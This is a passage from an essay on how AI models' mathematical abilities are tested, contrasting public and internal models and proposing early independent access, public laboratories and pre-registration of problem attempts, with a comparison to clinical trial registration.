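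### Public models and internal ones

Tests of public models can also be out of date before they begin. First Proof started testing ChatGPT 5.5 Pro eight days after OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The public model scored about half in June. By September, AI had also produced the Jacobian counterexample, the ten Astra proofs and the Navier–Stokes result. A mathematician who planned her year around the June score would have been badly unprepared for these results.

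First Proof's rule excluded Google's mathematical system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs his own informal AI tests, told Castelvecchi at the time that he would have liked to see the leading companies' internal models tested, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is".

The June score was still a fair measure of how often a public system could prove a typical unpublished result on its own, which is what First Proof was designed to test. The later breakthroughs were the best results of stronger systems, sometimes with expert guidance or vast amounts of computing, and a model can produce a few of those while failing at most of what people give it. GPT-6 Astra solved two of Bloom's 68 problems even though an earlier internal version had settled ten others. Researchers need the success rate to decide whether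 to use a model this month, and the best result to anticipate what the models on sale next year may do.

### How to test sooner and more openly

Companies could let outsiders test a model before announcing what it has done. They already show unreleased models to people they want to persuade. When OpenAI published its ten proofs in August, Astra had no release date, but Sam Altman had just demonstrated it to policymakers in Washington, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Any launch would also have to go through a federal safety review. A mathematical test in the same period would add little delay, because First Proof's October run took at most 24 hours for each system.

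The terms of early access would matter more than its timing. If the company could choose the testers or veto publication, their reports would be another kind of testimonial. Testers would need to set the problems, see the prompts and have the right to publish a bad score. They should also report results for internal and public models separately, so that nobody buys a subscription because of results from a model that subscribers can't use. Companies may refuse these terms, and testers can't force them to agree.

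Public laboratories would make assessment less dependent on the companies' goodwill. The *Leiden Declaration* asks governments to pay for public computing, and Tao's Open Math OS offers mathematicians open-source models. But open models can't yet replace the best commercial ones. In October First Proof tested Humanize, which uses Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Its answers cost about $2,000 in total and all contained major errors. Reviewers thought Humanize was generally weaker than the leading model of the previous December.

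For now, a public laboratory would do better to buy access to commercial models and spend most of its budget on people. It could employ mathematicians to write and grade problems all year, much as the hurricane center employs staff to check forecasts. First Proof currently relies on busy academics who give up two days at a time. Permanent staff could not cover every specialism, so the laboratory would still need outside referees for some answers.

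A company could also register its attempts in advance by giving an independent body the list of problems, the model version and the budget before running the model. It would later have to report the result for every problem on the list. To avoid tipping off competitors, it could register an encrypted list and unlock it afterwards, as First Proof did with its answers in February. The advisory group already asks companies to report how many problems their models failed to solve, and registration would let outsiders check that number.

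Some evidence from medicine suggests that registration changes what gets reported. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had begun to register their trials and declare in advance what they would measure, only two of 25 did. Other things also changed over those years, including the treatments, so registration can't explain the whole drop.

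AI companies could evade registration more easily than drug companies can. A drug trial is hard to hide because it involves hundreds of patients and doctors, but an AI company can run a model on a thousand problems over a weekend, register the ones it solved, and then run the model again officially. Registration would therefore work best with problems that outsiders choose and reveal only when the official run begins.
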